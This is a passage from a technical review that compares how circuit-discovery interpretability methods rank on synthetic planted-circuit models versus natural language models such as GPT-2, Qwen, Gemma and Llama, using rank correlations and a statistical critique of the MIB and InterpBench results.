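| EActP | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| *Random scores* | *0.44* | *0.75* | *0.72* |

### Calculating the correlation

To get the rank correlation, one ranks the methods from best to worst in each column, gives tied methods the average of the places they share, and takes the difference *d* between each method's two ranks. For GPT-2, this gives:

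| Method | Rank on planted model | Rank on GPT-2 | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 3 | 8 | −5 | 25 |
| UGS | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 9 |
| IFR | 6.5 | 10 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| NAP-IG | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| NAP | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
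| EActP | 10 | 1 | 9 | 81 |

The squared differences add up to 165. The textbook formula for *n* methods without ties is

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 165}{990} = 0.
$$

Ties change the answer slightly. The exact version is

$$
\rho = \frac{A + B - \sum d^2}{2\sqrt{AB}},
$$

where *A* and *B* are the sums of squared deviations of each column's ranks from their mean. Here *A* is 82 and *B* is 77.5, so ρ = −5.5/159.4, or −0.03. The planted model's ranking therefore says nothing about the order of the ten methods on GPT-2 as a whole.

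On Qwen-2.5, the squared differences in rank add up to only 57.5, which gives a correlation of 0.65. With ten methods, that is just enough to be significant at the 5% level.

The results don't establish that the planted model predicts Qwen but not GPT-2, because the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely. The approximate 95% intervals run from about −0.66 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and from 0.01 to 0.91 for Qwen. Both are probably too narrow, because they treat the ten methods as independent when seven are variants of attribution patching.

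EActP ranks last on the planted model and first on GPT-2, which accounts for nearly half of the disagreement between the two rankings (81 of the 165). Without EActP, the correlation with the planted model's ranking is 0.35 for GPT-2 and 0.58 for Qwen.

Rounding matters less. After rounding, four methods tie with a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2, and two tie with an AUROC of 0.71 on the planted model. Depending on how one breaks these ties, the GPT-2 correlation falls between −0.19 and 0.10.

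Mueller and colleagues also have a private test set, whose names and objects don't appear in the public data. With CMD scores from this set, the correlation with the planted model becomes 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for Qwen. The change is small, but the Qwen correlation is no longer statistically significant.

### Other models and the other faithfulness measure

The researchers ran only seven of the methods on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, because EActP, UGS and the optimal-ablation version of EAP needed too much compute for models of that size. The table below gives the correlation between AUROC on the planted model and each faithfulness measure on IOI. A positive value always means agreement.

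| Natural model | Methods compared | Correlation with CMD ranking | Correlation with CPR ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | all ten | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | all ten | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 Small | nine, without EActP | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | nine, without EActP | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Small | the seven run on every model | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | the seven run on every model | 0.67 | 0.45 |
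| Gemma-2 2B | the seven run on every model | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | the seven run on every model | 0.62 | 0.58 |

For the seven methods that ran everywhere, all eight correlations are positive, and those for CMD are between 0.47 and 0.67. None is significant alone, since a correlation across only seven methods must reach about 0.79. They also can't be pooled as separate experiments, because every row uses the same ranking from the same planted model. If that ranking is a fluke of one training run, it affects all eight correlations.

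Still, correlations around 0.6 are about as high as can reasonably be expected. In Tan and colleagues' planted-circuit models, recovery and CMD had correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 when only the measure changed. So for the seven methods, the switch from synthetic to natural models explains little of why the CMD correlations fall short of 1. The correlations for CPR are lower, particularly on Gemma.

The drop from 0.65 to 0.27 on Qwen with all ten methods is again mostly due to EActP, which ranks ninth by CMD but third by CPR, at 1.21. Counterfactual EAP falls from fourth by CMD to last by CPR. Its CPR of 0.26 is slightly worse than that of random scores.

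### Whether the winner carries over

The best method on the planted model, EAP-IG-activations, is also a good choice for IOI on natural models. Its CMD is the best on Qwen and Gemma, tied for the best on Llama, and within 0.01 of the best on GPT-2.

This result is encouraging, but it is partly luck. Five of the ten methods have a CMD on GPT-2 within 0.01 of the best, so a random pick would have worked half the time. The top two methods on the planted model differ by only 0.03 AUROC. If their order had been reversed, the researcher would have picked EAP with mean ablation, whose CMD on GPT-2 is 0.29, compared with 0.02 for the best method.

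Choosing EAP-IG-activations also looks worse on harder tasks. Mueller and colleagues ran the methods on the ARC school science questions. On the easy questions in Llama, EAP-IG-activations had a CMD of 0.30, while two other methods did better, at 0.11. On the hard ones, it had 0.37 and the best method had 0.18. The planted model carries out a simplified IOI circuit, and there is no obvious reason why results on it would predict performance on science questions.

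For CPR, the top method on the planted model, EAP-IG-activations, does less well on natural models. It is first or tied for first in only two of the eleven combinations of natural model and task. EAP-IG-inputs is first or tied for first in six, and Mueller and colleagues consider it the best method overall on natural models. On the planted model, EAP-IG-inputs ties for sixth with IFR.

### Which pairs keep their order

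Ten methods can be paired in 45 ways. On GPT-2, 19 pairs have the same order as on the planted model, 19 have the opposite order, and seven are tied on at least one of the two models. On Qwen, 32 pairs agree with the planted model, 12 disagree and one is tied.

Of the 19 reversals on GPT-2, nine involve EActP, which lost to every other method on the planted model and beat every other method on GPT-2. Eight more involve EAP with mean or optimal ablation, and the last two involve IFR. No pair is reversed among the other six methods, but most of that agreement is unsurprising. Only nine of their pairs aren't tied, and eight of those compare an edge method with a node method. The ninth compares NAP-IG with NAP. So for these six, the ranking on the planted model correctly predicts that edge methods beat node methods and that integrated gradients improve NAP. Its ordering of the four edge methods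 can't be checked, because they all have the same CMD on GPT-2.

These two predictions also hold beyond GPT-2. Counterfactual EAP has a lower CMD than NAP in all eleven combinations of natural model and task, and NAP-IG has a lower CMD than NAP in ten. But part of edge methods' advantage comes from how methods are scored. On natural models, the weighted edge count penalizes node methods, and on the planted model, node methods can't distinguish a neuron's correct outgoing edges from its wrong ones. Edge methods would probably beat node methods on any model where circuits use only some of each component's outgoing edges.

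Mean ablation gives the opposite result. On the planted model, EAP does better with mean ablation (0.78) than with counterfactual ablation (0.73). In all eleven natural combinations, EAP does worse by CMD with mean ablation, sometimes by a lot. This is the most consistent failure of prediction in the data.

The measure could explain much of this. Mueller and colleagues say they expected counterfactual ablation to win on natural models, since they also used it to evaluate the circuits. A method that uses the same ablation as the test has an advantage by CMD, but not by AUROC, which only compares the edge scores with the known circuit. Without EActP and the mean- and optimal-ablation versions of EAP, the correlation rises to 0.71 for GPT-2 and 0.70 for Qwen. I put little weight on those numbers, because removing the methods that disagree is bound to improve the agreement. They do show that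 removing three methods is enough to take the correlation from about zero to fairly strong.

### Why exact patching fails on the planted model

EActP has the strangest results in the table. On GPT-2, it does slightly better than counterfactual EAP, as expected, since EAP only approximates it. On the planted model, EActP gets an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.44 for random scores.

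Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why EActP isn't always best. They ran it on fewer examples than the other methods to save time, and it ignores interactions between edges because it ablates them one at a time.

Neither explanation seems enough to explain the result on the planted model. A shortage of examples should matter least there, because the model is tiny and EActP takes little compute to run on it. It is a better explanation for Qwen, where EActP also has a poor CMD. Ablating edges one at a time seems a weak explanation because EAP also estimates each edge's effect separately, and it did well. Redundant edges would also mostly score near zero, like edges outside the circuit, which should pull AUROC towards 0.5 rather than far below it.

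EActP's ranking contains a good deal of information despite its AUROC of 0.28. Reversed, it would score 0.72, slightly more than EAP-IG-inputs. NAP's would go from 0.30 to 0.70. An obvious possible cause is the treatment of negative scores. Mueller and colleagues don't specify whether they used signed or absolute scores for AUROC. Signed scores would put circuit edges that push against the right answer at the bottom of the ranking. But that would lower EAP's AUROC too, unless its estimates often have a different sign from the true effects.

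EActP's low score may also come from a flaw in the official circuit. The planted model follows the design by Gupta and colleagues, in which each step of the circuit takes up a whole layer. Training makes the layer as a whole perform the step but does not fix how its heads divide the work, so a head could do very little and still belong to the official circuit. EActP would then lose AUROC for correctly giving that head's edges low scores. This would not by itself explain why EAP did not also score poorly.

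Rerunning EActP on the planted model with more examples, and ranking its edges both ways, would take little work and would confirm or rule out at least the first two explanations. Until then, the method's last place shouldn't count as strong evidence that synthetic models give misleading rankings, because it might be due to this one model or scoring script.

Random scores should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but the random row averaged 0.44 over three seeds. So differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between neighbouring methods may mean very little on this model, and differences of that size determine most of the order among the top seven.

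### Why a tie with IFR is misleading

IFR and EAP-IG-inputs tie at 0.71 on the planted model, but IFR does much worse than EAP-IG-inputs on natural models. For IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.04 and IFR has 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 of random scores. In Llama, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.01, IFR has 0.83, and random scores have 0.74. IFR is also worse than random scores on CPR in Llama, where it gets 0.09, random scores get 0.25, and EAP-IG-inputs gets 2.08.

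The number of examples and the sign of the scores don't explain IFR's poor IOI results as easily as they do EActP's, since IFR never produces negative scores. IFR is also the only one of the ten methods that doesn't rely on the effect of an ablation. The resemblance it measures between components' outputs and inputs evidently correlates with circuit membership in the planted model, but not in Gemma and Llama, at least for IOI. IFR can still be useful on natural models, since its CMD for arithmetic in Llama is 0.22, far better than the 0.75 of random scores.

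IFR's failure is more worrying than EActP's for anyone who wants to use synthetic models to certify methods. A user who trusted the planted model would have rejected EActP and missed a good method for GPT-2, but would also have accepted IFR as equal to EAP-IG-inputs and studied circuits in Llama that were worse than random ones.

### Earlier evidence from ACDC

Two years before MIB, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) on two compiled models and several natural ones. HISP is essentially node attribution patching that takes absolute scores and normalises them within each layer.

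The study has an advantage over MIB because it scores edges by the same measure, the area under the ROC curve, on both compiled and natural models. For the natural models, however, it scores them against imperfect circuits found by hand. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges.

The natural tasks are IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, and Docstring, in which a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The researchers ran the methods on these tasks with two objectives, KL divergence and a task-specific metric. One compiled model computes the fraction of tokens that are x, and the other reverses a list. The objective for both was the squared distance between outputs. All scores below use counterfactual ablation.

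| Task and objective | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, fraction of x | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Compiled, reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| IOI, task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than, task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
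| Docstring, task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

With KL divergence, ACDC ranks first, Subnetwork Probing second and HISP third on all three natural tasks. On the compiled models, HISP ties with ACDC for first on the x program and is first alone on the reversal program, and Subnetwork Probing is last on both. The rank correlation with the natural order is 0 for the x program and −0.5 for the reversal program. The paper's main text lists reversal among the tasks where ACDC did best, but its table puts HISP well ahead.

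With KL divergence, the order of ACDC and Subnetwork Probing carries over from synthetic to natural models. ACDC is ahead on both compiled models, though by only 0.007 on the reversal program, and on all three natural tasks. Gupta and colleagues later found it clearly ahead on their planted-circuit models too. With the task metric, however, Subnetwork Probing beats ACDC on IOI and, by 0.35, on Greater-Than.

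A comparison of three methods can't support much of a conclusion, because two unrelated rankings of three methods would match exactly one time in six. The study does show that scores depend heavily on decisions other than the choice of method. On the reversal program, ACDC scores 0.200 when it replaces activations with counterfactual ones, but it recovers the circuit perfectly, at any positive threshold, when it replaces them with zeros. That change is larger than any gap between methods in the table. On IOI, switching the objective from KL divergence to the task metric reverses the order of all three methods on the same model.

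The very low scores partly reflect how Conmy and colleagues drew the curves. Between two measured points, they assumed the worst performance consistent with both, so a method that produced only a few distinct circuits could score far below 0.5 without being worse than chance.

They also tested the methods on a natural task without using a hand-found circuit. In this induction task, a small language model has to complete a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, such as the second "Dursley" in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". When they plotted the KL divergence between circuit and model against the number of edges, ACDC had a slight advantage for circuits above 20 edges. This matches the KL rows of the table and gives some reason to think that the ranking on natural models isn't just a product of unreliable hand-found circuits.

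### Perfect scores that cannot rank anything

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested Edge Pruning, a learned-mask method, on the same two compiled programs and on GPT-2 Small. It recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. On GPT-2 Small, they compared it with ACDC and EAP on four tasks, measuring faithfulness by the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the model's. Unlike earlier researchers, they evaluated circuits on separate test examples, so a method couldn't do well by fitting the examples used to find the circuit.

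On GPT-2, the differences between methods depended on the task. On IOI with a single sentence template, and on a task about choosing the right pronoun for a name, Edge Pruning was better than the other methods for small circuits and about as good for larger ones. It was clearly better than them on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates. On the 30-template version, its circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's, which had 2.65 times as many edges.

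The compiled programs could not have shown this, because ACDC with zero ablation also recovers both of them perfectly and would tie with Edge Pruning at the maximum score. A test that competent methods pass perfectly can identify a method that fails, but it can't predict how the passing methods will rank. Planted-circuit models are harder, and the ten methods in MIB score from 0.28 to 0.81, which at least leaves room for a ranking.

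Bhaskar and colleagues also used an earlier ranking to choose which methods to compare with Edge Pruning. They left out other pruning methods because Conmy and colleagues had found them much worse than ACDC. For Subnetwork Probing, that finding seems inconsistent with the table above, where it is within 0.05 of ACDC on every natural task with KL divergence and ahead on two with the task metric. Edge Pruning, which also learns a mask, later beat ACDC on GPT-2. The ranking of particular implementations was therefore a poor predictor of how well the same general approach could perform, even on the same natural model.

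## Whether synthetic testbeds agree with one another

The synthetic ranking in MIB comes from one planted-circuit model. If the same methods ranked differently on another planted-circuit model, neither ranking would be a good guide to their performance on GPT-2 or Llama, because the two planted-circuit models are much more similar to each other than to either natural model.

Three groups have ranked methods on models with planted circuits. Gupta and colleagues used 16 models, Tan and colleagues used 16, and Mueller and colleagues used one. All three report edge AUROC, so any differences between their rankings can't come from one group measuring recovery and another measuring faithfulness.

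### Five methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and both the node and edge versions of Subnetwork Probing. To draw the ROC curves, they varied the threshold for ACDC and the strength of the sparsity penalty for Subnetwork Probing. Node Subnetwork Probing doesn't score edges, so they counted an edge as found if the method found both nodes it connects. They also merged each head's query, key and value inputs, because training had constrained only whole heads.

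They calculated the Vargha-Delaney effect size for each pair of methods. This is the probability that the first method's AUROC on a random model is higher than the second's on an independently chosen random model, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they treat anything above 0.71 as large. The table lists the better-performing method in each pair first.

| Pair | Effect size | *p*-value |
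|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| ACDC over node Subnetwork Probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.10 |
| ACDC over edge Subnetwork Probing | 0.541 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.889 | 0.0006 |
| EAP-IG over node Subnetwork Probing | 0.684 | 0.001 |
| EAP-IG over edge Subnetwork Probing | 0.514 | 0.31 |
| Edge Subnetwork Probing over EAP | 0.887 | 0.00003 |
| Edge over node Subnetwork Probing | 0.645 | 0.02 |
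| Node Subnetwork Probing over EAP | 0.844 | 0.0002 |

ACDC ranked first and plain EAP ranked last by a wide margin. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant, so Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference.

The paper is inconsistent about edge Subnetwork Probing. One passage describes it as a "close third" to ACDC and EAP-IG because it didn't differ significantly from EAP-IG, but the conclusion describes ACDC as "substantially better" than both forms of Subnetwork Probing. An effect size of 0.541 has a *p*-value below 0.05 but is too small to count even as a small effect on the paper's own scale.

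The *p*-values probably don't come from the test the paper names, the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of 16 scores as unrelated. With an effect size of 0.541, that test would give a *p*-value of about 0.7, not 0.03. The published values fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test much better. It compares two methods model by model, which suits this experiment because every method ran on the same models. With 16 models, its smallest possible *p*-value is 2/2¹⁶, or 0.000031, which occurs only when one method beats the other on every model. The paper reports exactly this value for edge Subnetwork Probing against EAP.

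If so, the two descriptions of edge Subnetwork Probing are easier to reconcile. ACDC beat it fairly consistently, but by margins small compared with the differences between models, so "close third" is the better description.

Running ten tests also makes false positives more likely. After Holm's standard correction for this, six of the ten differences remain significant. ACDC and EAP-IG still beat node Subnetwork Probing, and all four other methods still beat plain EAP. ACDC's lead over edge Subnetwork Probing and edge Subnetwork Probing's lead over the node version are no longer significant.

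Even these results don't hold on every model. In Case 33, where the model has to decide whether each token's length is odd or even, ACDC ranked fourth out of five methods, ahead of only EAP. Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work.

### EAP's recovery on models from the same collection

Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on 16 models. Fifteen came from InterpBench, and they trained the other themselves with the same procedure, from a program in the TracrBench collection. The table gives their median AUROCs with every available cutoff, next to the ranking implied by Gupta and colleagues' pairwise comparisons.

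| Method | Place in Gupta and colleagues | Median AUROC in Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1 | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 2 | 0.975 |
| EAP | 5 | 0.960 |
| Edge Subnetwork Probing | 3 | 0.855 |
| Node Subnetwork Probing | 4 | 0.848 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.7. ACDC and EAP-IG keep the top two places, and eight of the ten pairs keep their order. The other two pairs reverse. In one of them, plain EAP appears to have lost to edge Subnetwork Probing on every one of Gupta and colleagues' models, but here its median is 0.105 higher. With only five methods, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

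Tan and colleagues built two of the methods, Graph Circuit Learning and an adaptation of PGExplainer that trains a small network to turn a transformer's weights into a mask over its edges. Both get their best rankings when scored at MIB's ten circuit sizes, where they score 0.946 and 0.950 respectively and only EAP-IG beats them. When scored at every cutoff, both fall behind ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP.

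EAP's recovery is harder to attribute to the curve. Subnetwork Probing's curve has few points in the rerun, which may lower its score. But Gupta and colleagues also drew its curve by varying the penalty, and in their results it easily beat EAP.

A more plausible cause is how the researchers turned EAP's scores into circuits. Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose between signed and absolute scores, and between taking the top edges and a greedy search. Gupta and colleagues mention only dropping edges that score below a threshold. If they used signed scores, edges with large negative scores would have been removed first, even ones that belonged to the circuit. The loss may also have mattered. Gupta and colleagues used mean absolute error for numerical tasks and cross-entropy for classification with EAP and EAP-IG, but squared distance and KL divergence with ACDC and Subnetwork Probing.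 They suspect that very small gradients limited the performance of EAP and Subnetwork Probing.

The choice of models could also explain part of the disagreement. In the rerun, EAP's mean AUROC is 0.896 and its median is 0.960, so its AUROC on the worse half of the models must average about 0.8, compared with more than 0.9 for ACDC. EAP therefore works very well on many planted models and poorly on some, and a sample with more of the difficult ones would lower its rank.

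Integrated gradients seem to help mainly on the models where EAP fails. When Tan and colleagues let each method keep no more edges than the true circuit has, median precision across the 16 models was 0.600 for EAP and 0.583 for EAP-IG, and median recall was nearly the same. But EAP-IG's mean precision was much higher. So on a typical model in this set, EAP loses little by using a single gradient.

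### Forty-six versions of one method

A comparison of five methods is coarse, but Tan and colleagues also tested 46 versions of Graph Circuit Learning on two separate sets of synthetic models. The versions differ in how they represent the transformer as a graph, what kind of neural network they use, how they pass information between parts of the graph, and how they treat query, key and value inputs during training.

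Tan and colleagues first scored each version by five-fold cross-validation on 25 models. They then trained each version on all 25 and tested it on 16 held-out models. They don't report the correlation between the two sets of scores, but their tables give a rank correlation of 0.52 between cross-validation AUROC and median held-out AUROC across the 46 versions.

The version with the best cross-validation score (0.942) ranked seventh on the held-out models, with a median of 0.946. The best version on the held-out models, at 0.962, had ranked tenth in cross-validation. Another version fell from fourth in cross-validation to last on the held-out models, with a median of 0.816.

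Some of this is noise. Many of the versions score within 0.01 or 0.02 of each other, and the median for the one that fell to last place varied by about 0.08 between random seeds. Luck also raised the cross-validation scores, because Tan and colleagues kept the best of 18 settings for each version. Comparisons of methods that differ more should be more stable.

Still, the correlation of 0.52 between rankings on two sets of synthetic models helps put another result in context. For the seven methods that ran on every model in MIB, the planted and natural rankings have correlations of around 0.6. The two comparisons cover different methods, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But since rankings on two sets of synthetic models can disagree as much, correlations of around 0.6 are weak evidence that the natural model caused the disagreement.

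Cross-validation on the first set of synthetic models predicted the full order of the 46 versions on the second, held-out set only moderately, but it predicted the effect of one change much better. In 18 pairs, the two versions differ only in whether parts of the graph that are connected in the transformer can exchange information. Of these pairs, 16 have the same order in cross-validation and on the held-out models, one is tied on the held-out models, and one reverses. Allowing the exchange usually helped, and in the two pairs where it hurt in cross-validation, it also hurt on the held-out models.

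### Repeated circuits

InterpBench's 86 models provide far fewer than 86 independent tests. Tan and colleagues checked the collection for duplicates to avoid splitting related models between their training and test sets. They left out the IOI models, of which they count two, and audited the other 84. One of the released models was defective. After merging the query, key and value inputs, they found that another 48 had the same circuit as one of eight models they kept.

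The eight circuits therefore account for 56 models, or about two thirds of the collection. The 83 working models that Tan and colleagues audited have 35 distinct circuits, but some of these circuits are still closely related. For example, two models can have programs with the same structure, or circuits that differ only in how their components are labelled. When Tan and colleagues grouped the models using five tests for this kind of similarity, they found at most 22 groups.

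Two models with the same circuit aren't worthless as separate tests, because they have different weights and usually perform different tasks. How much the second one adds depends on how similarly a method scores on both. If *m* models share a circuit, and the correlation between a method's scores on any two of them is *r*, then they carry as much information about its average score as

$$
m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}
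$$

independent models. When *r* is 0, they count as *m* models, and when *r* is 1, they count as one. The 56 models average seven to a circuit. If *r* were 0.5, each group of seven would be worth 1.75 models, and all 56 would be worth 14.

The 16 main models in Gupta and colleagues probably have a similar problem. In eight of them, mean ablation has the same effect, to two decimal places, for every component in the circuit, as it would if each circuit had only one component. Single-component circuits are also plausible given their tasks, most of which handle each token separately, such as by abbreviating it or classifying it by its emojis. If the eight models share a circuit, the 16 models count as about 10 independent models when *r* is 0.5 and nine when *r* is 1.

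With nine independent models, a method that won on all of them would have a *p*-value of 0.004 in the signed-rank test. EAP lost nearly every comparison, so its losses would probably still be significant. The results with *p*-values of 0.02 and 0.03 would be doubtful even before correcting for the number of tests.

Case 33 is one of the eight models. If it has the same circuit as the others, ACDC can do worse than three other methods on one model and still do well on other models with the same circuit. This would make rankings based on a single model even less reliable.

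Tan and colleagues' 16 held-out models are a better sample in this respect, because each comes from a different group. They acknowledge that their five tests don't capture every way two models can be related, but the rerun still deserves somewhat more weight where the two studies disagree about EAP.

There are also fewer good synthetic models than programs to build them from. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 models based on TracrBench programs and kept only eight. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Models pass such a check only if this kind of training can handle their tasks, so a larger collection would not necessarily be much more varied.

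The training procedure also changed. For the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues patched one component outside the circuit at a time, which allows backup components like those in GPT-2. For the 69 or so models they added later, they patched a random half of the outside components at once to discourage such backups. Tan and colleagues drew on the whole collection, so some of the difference between the studies could come from the training procedure.

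### EAP and EAP-IG on the planted IOI model

On the planted IOI model of Mueller and colleagues, plain EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71. In both InterpBench comparisons, EAP-IG scored higher than EAP, and in Gupta and colleagues' comparison that lead was one of the largest gaps between any two methods.

But the comparison may involve two different versions of EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues cite the same paper for their EAP-IG that Mueller and colleagues cite for EAP-IG-activations. That version scored 0.81 on the planted IOI model, well above EAP. If it matches the version Gupta and colleagues used, the two testbeds agree. Tan and colleagues used the same software as Gupta and colleagues, so their result belongs with this version too.

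Even if EAP-IG-inputs is the right counterpart, a gap of 0.02 on one model is too small to contradict results from 16 models. It is smaller than the effect of several choices that differed between the studies:

- **Task.** The InterpBench models perform small algorithmic tasks, many with simpler circuits than the one for IOI. Tan and colleagues left IOI out, so the planted IOI model has no task in common with the other two testbeds.
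- **Loss.** Mueller and colleagues gave the attribution methods a logit difference, while Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy or mean absolute error.
- **Examples.** Mueller and colleagues provide 10,000 training sentences for IOI, each with a fixed counterfactual. Gupta and colleagues generated between 20,000 and 120,000 random sequences per task to train their models.
- **Integration steps.** EAP-IG averaged over five points in MIB and ten in InterpBench.
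- **Ablation.** Switching EAP from counterfactual to mean ablation changes its score on the planted IOI model by more than twice the size of the gap.
- **Thresholds.** Mueller and colleagues calculated AUROC from ten circuit sizes, and Gupta and colleagues varied each method's own threshold or penalty. On Tan and colleagues' models, switching from ten sizes to every cutoff changed PGExplainer's median by 0.063.

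Mueller and colleagues didn't run ACDC or Subnetwork Probing on their planted model, so the only comparison all three testbeds share is EAP against EAP-IG. Its result on the IOI model depends on which version of EAP-IG one uses. Their learned-mask method, UGS, is the closest to edge Subnetwork Probing. It scores 0.74, nearly the same as EAP, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about EAP either.

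### Which orderings recur

ACDC beats node Subnetwork Probing on every synthetic testbed that includes both methods. It wins in both InterpBench comparisons and on the two compiled models that Conmy and colleagues used, although one of these wins is narrow. ACDC also beats edge Subnetwork Probing and EAP in both InterpBench comparisons when Tan and colleagues use every cutoff.

EAP-IG also beats EAP in both comparisons, and on the planted IOI model if one uses EAP-IG-activations. This is probably the most useful of the recurring results, because it concerns a modification of an existing method. The two sets of models also agreed on this kind of comparison for Graph Circuit Learning.

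Neither comparison settles whether ACDC or EAP-IG ranks higher. The difference between the two methods wasn't significant in the first, and in the second it depends on how one draws the ROC curve. Edge Subnetwork Probing ranks above node Subnetwork Probing in both, but its lead in the rerun's medians is only 0.007.

EAP's rank relative to Subnetwork Probing differs between the testbeds. On Gupta and colleagues' models, node Subnetwork Probing clearly beat EAP, which scores edges. This weakens the prediction that edge methods beat node methods, which held on the natural models in MIB. The prediction seems safer for edge and node versions of the same method, such as EAP and NAP, than for any edge method against any node method.

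Absolute scores also differ between testbeds. In all but five cases, ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the planted model that Gupta and colleagues trained from it. A score of 0.8 on one kind of synthetic model therefore can't be compared directly with 0.8 on another.

More testbeds would help, but they take a lot of work to build. Gupta later wrote on his website that ACDC "works best" on the benchmark and that EAP benefits greatly from integrated gradients. But he no longer thought the project had been useful, because getting the training to work had taken too long even for compiled programs, and the number of interventions grows exponentially if one tries to constrain everything. Using existing models would be easier. Gupta and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues each trained a planted IOI model, and running MIB's ten methods on both would show how much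 of the ranking depends on a single training run.

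## Whether natural models agree with one another

A ranking of methods on synthetic models is unlikely to predict their ranking on a natural model better than a ranking on another natural model does. Agreement between natural models therefore sets a rough ceiling. A rank correlation of 0.6 between synthetic and natural models would be a much better result if natural models correlated with one another at 0.5 than if they correlated at 0.95. MIB provides the data to estimate this ceiling, because Mueller and colleagues ran the same methods on several natural models and scored them all by CMD and CPR.

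### The same task in GPT-2 and Qwen

For the ten methods on IOI, the CMD rankings on GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 have a correlation of 0.47. Most of the disagreement comes from EActP, which contributes 64 of the total squared rank difference of 85. Without EActP, the correlation is 0.89. The correlations on the private test set are almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.91.

Over ten methods, the planted model's ranking correlates better with Qwen's (0.65) than GPT-2's does (0.47). This is weak evidence in the planted model's favour, because the approximate 95% interval for the GPT-2 correlation is −0.25 to 0.85. But it does mean that a low correlation between a synthetic and a natural model isn't enough to show that the synthetic model is at fault. Without EActP, the natural models' rankings correlate much better with each other (0.89) than the planted model's does with Qwen's (0.58) or GPT-2's (0.35).

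So the ceiling depends heavily on whether EActP is an outlier. Its CMD is the best of the ten on GPT-2 (0.02) and the second worst on Qwen (0.49). If it did badly on Qwen only because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples than the other methods, it makes sense to leave it out. But they also point out that GPT-2 is smaller and less capable than the other models and may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms. If it does, EActP's worse result on Qwen reflects a real difference between natural models, and 0.47 is the better estimate of the ceiling.

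### New methods from the 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on MIB in which three teams submitted eight circuit-discovery methods.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs to set the starting values for Edge Pruning, and their hybrid averages all four sets of scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in a separate *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they chose edges from them. The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), ablates complete paths from input to output, one at a time.

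The table compares the main submissions with three of MIB's baselines on the private test set. Each cell gives CMD first and CPR second.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.15 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.02 / 1.84 | 0.01 / 1.61 | 0.05 / 0.76 |
| EActP | 0.01 / 2.39 | 0.48 / 1.20 | 0.35 / 0.87 |
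| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| IPE | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

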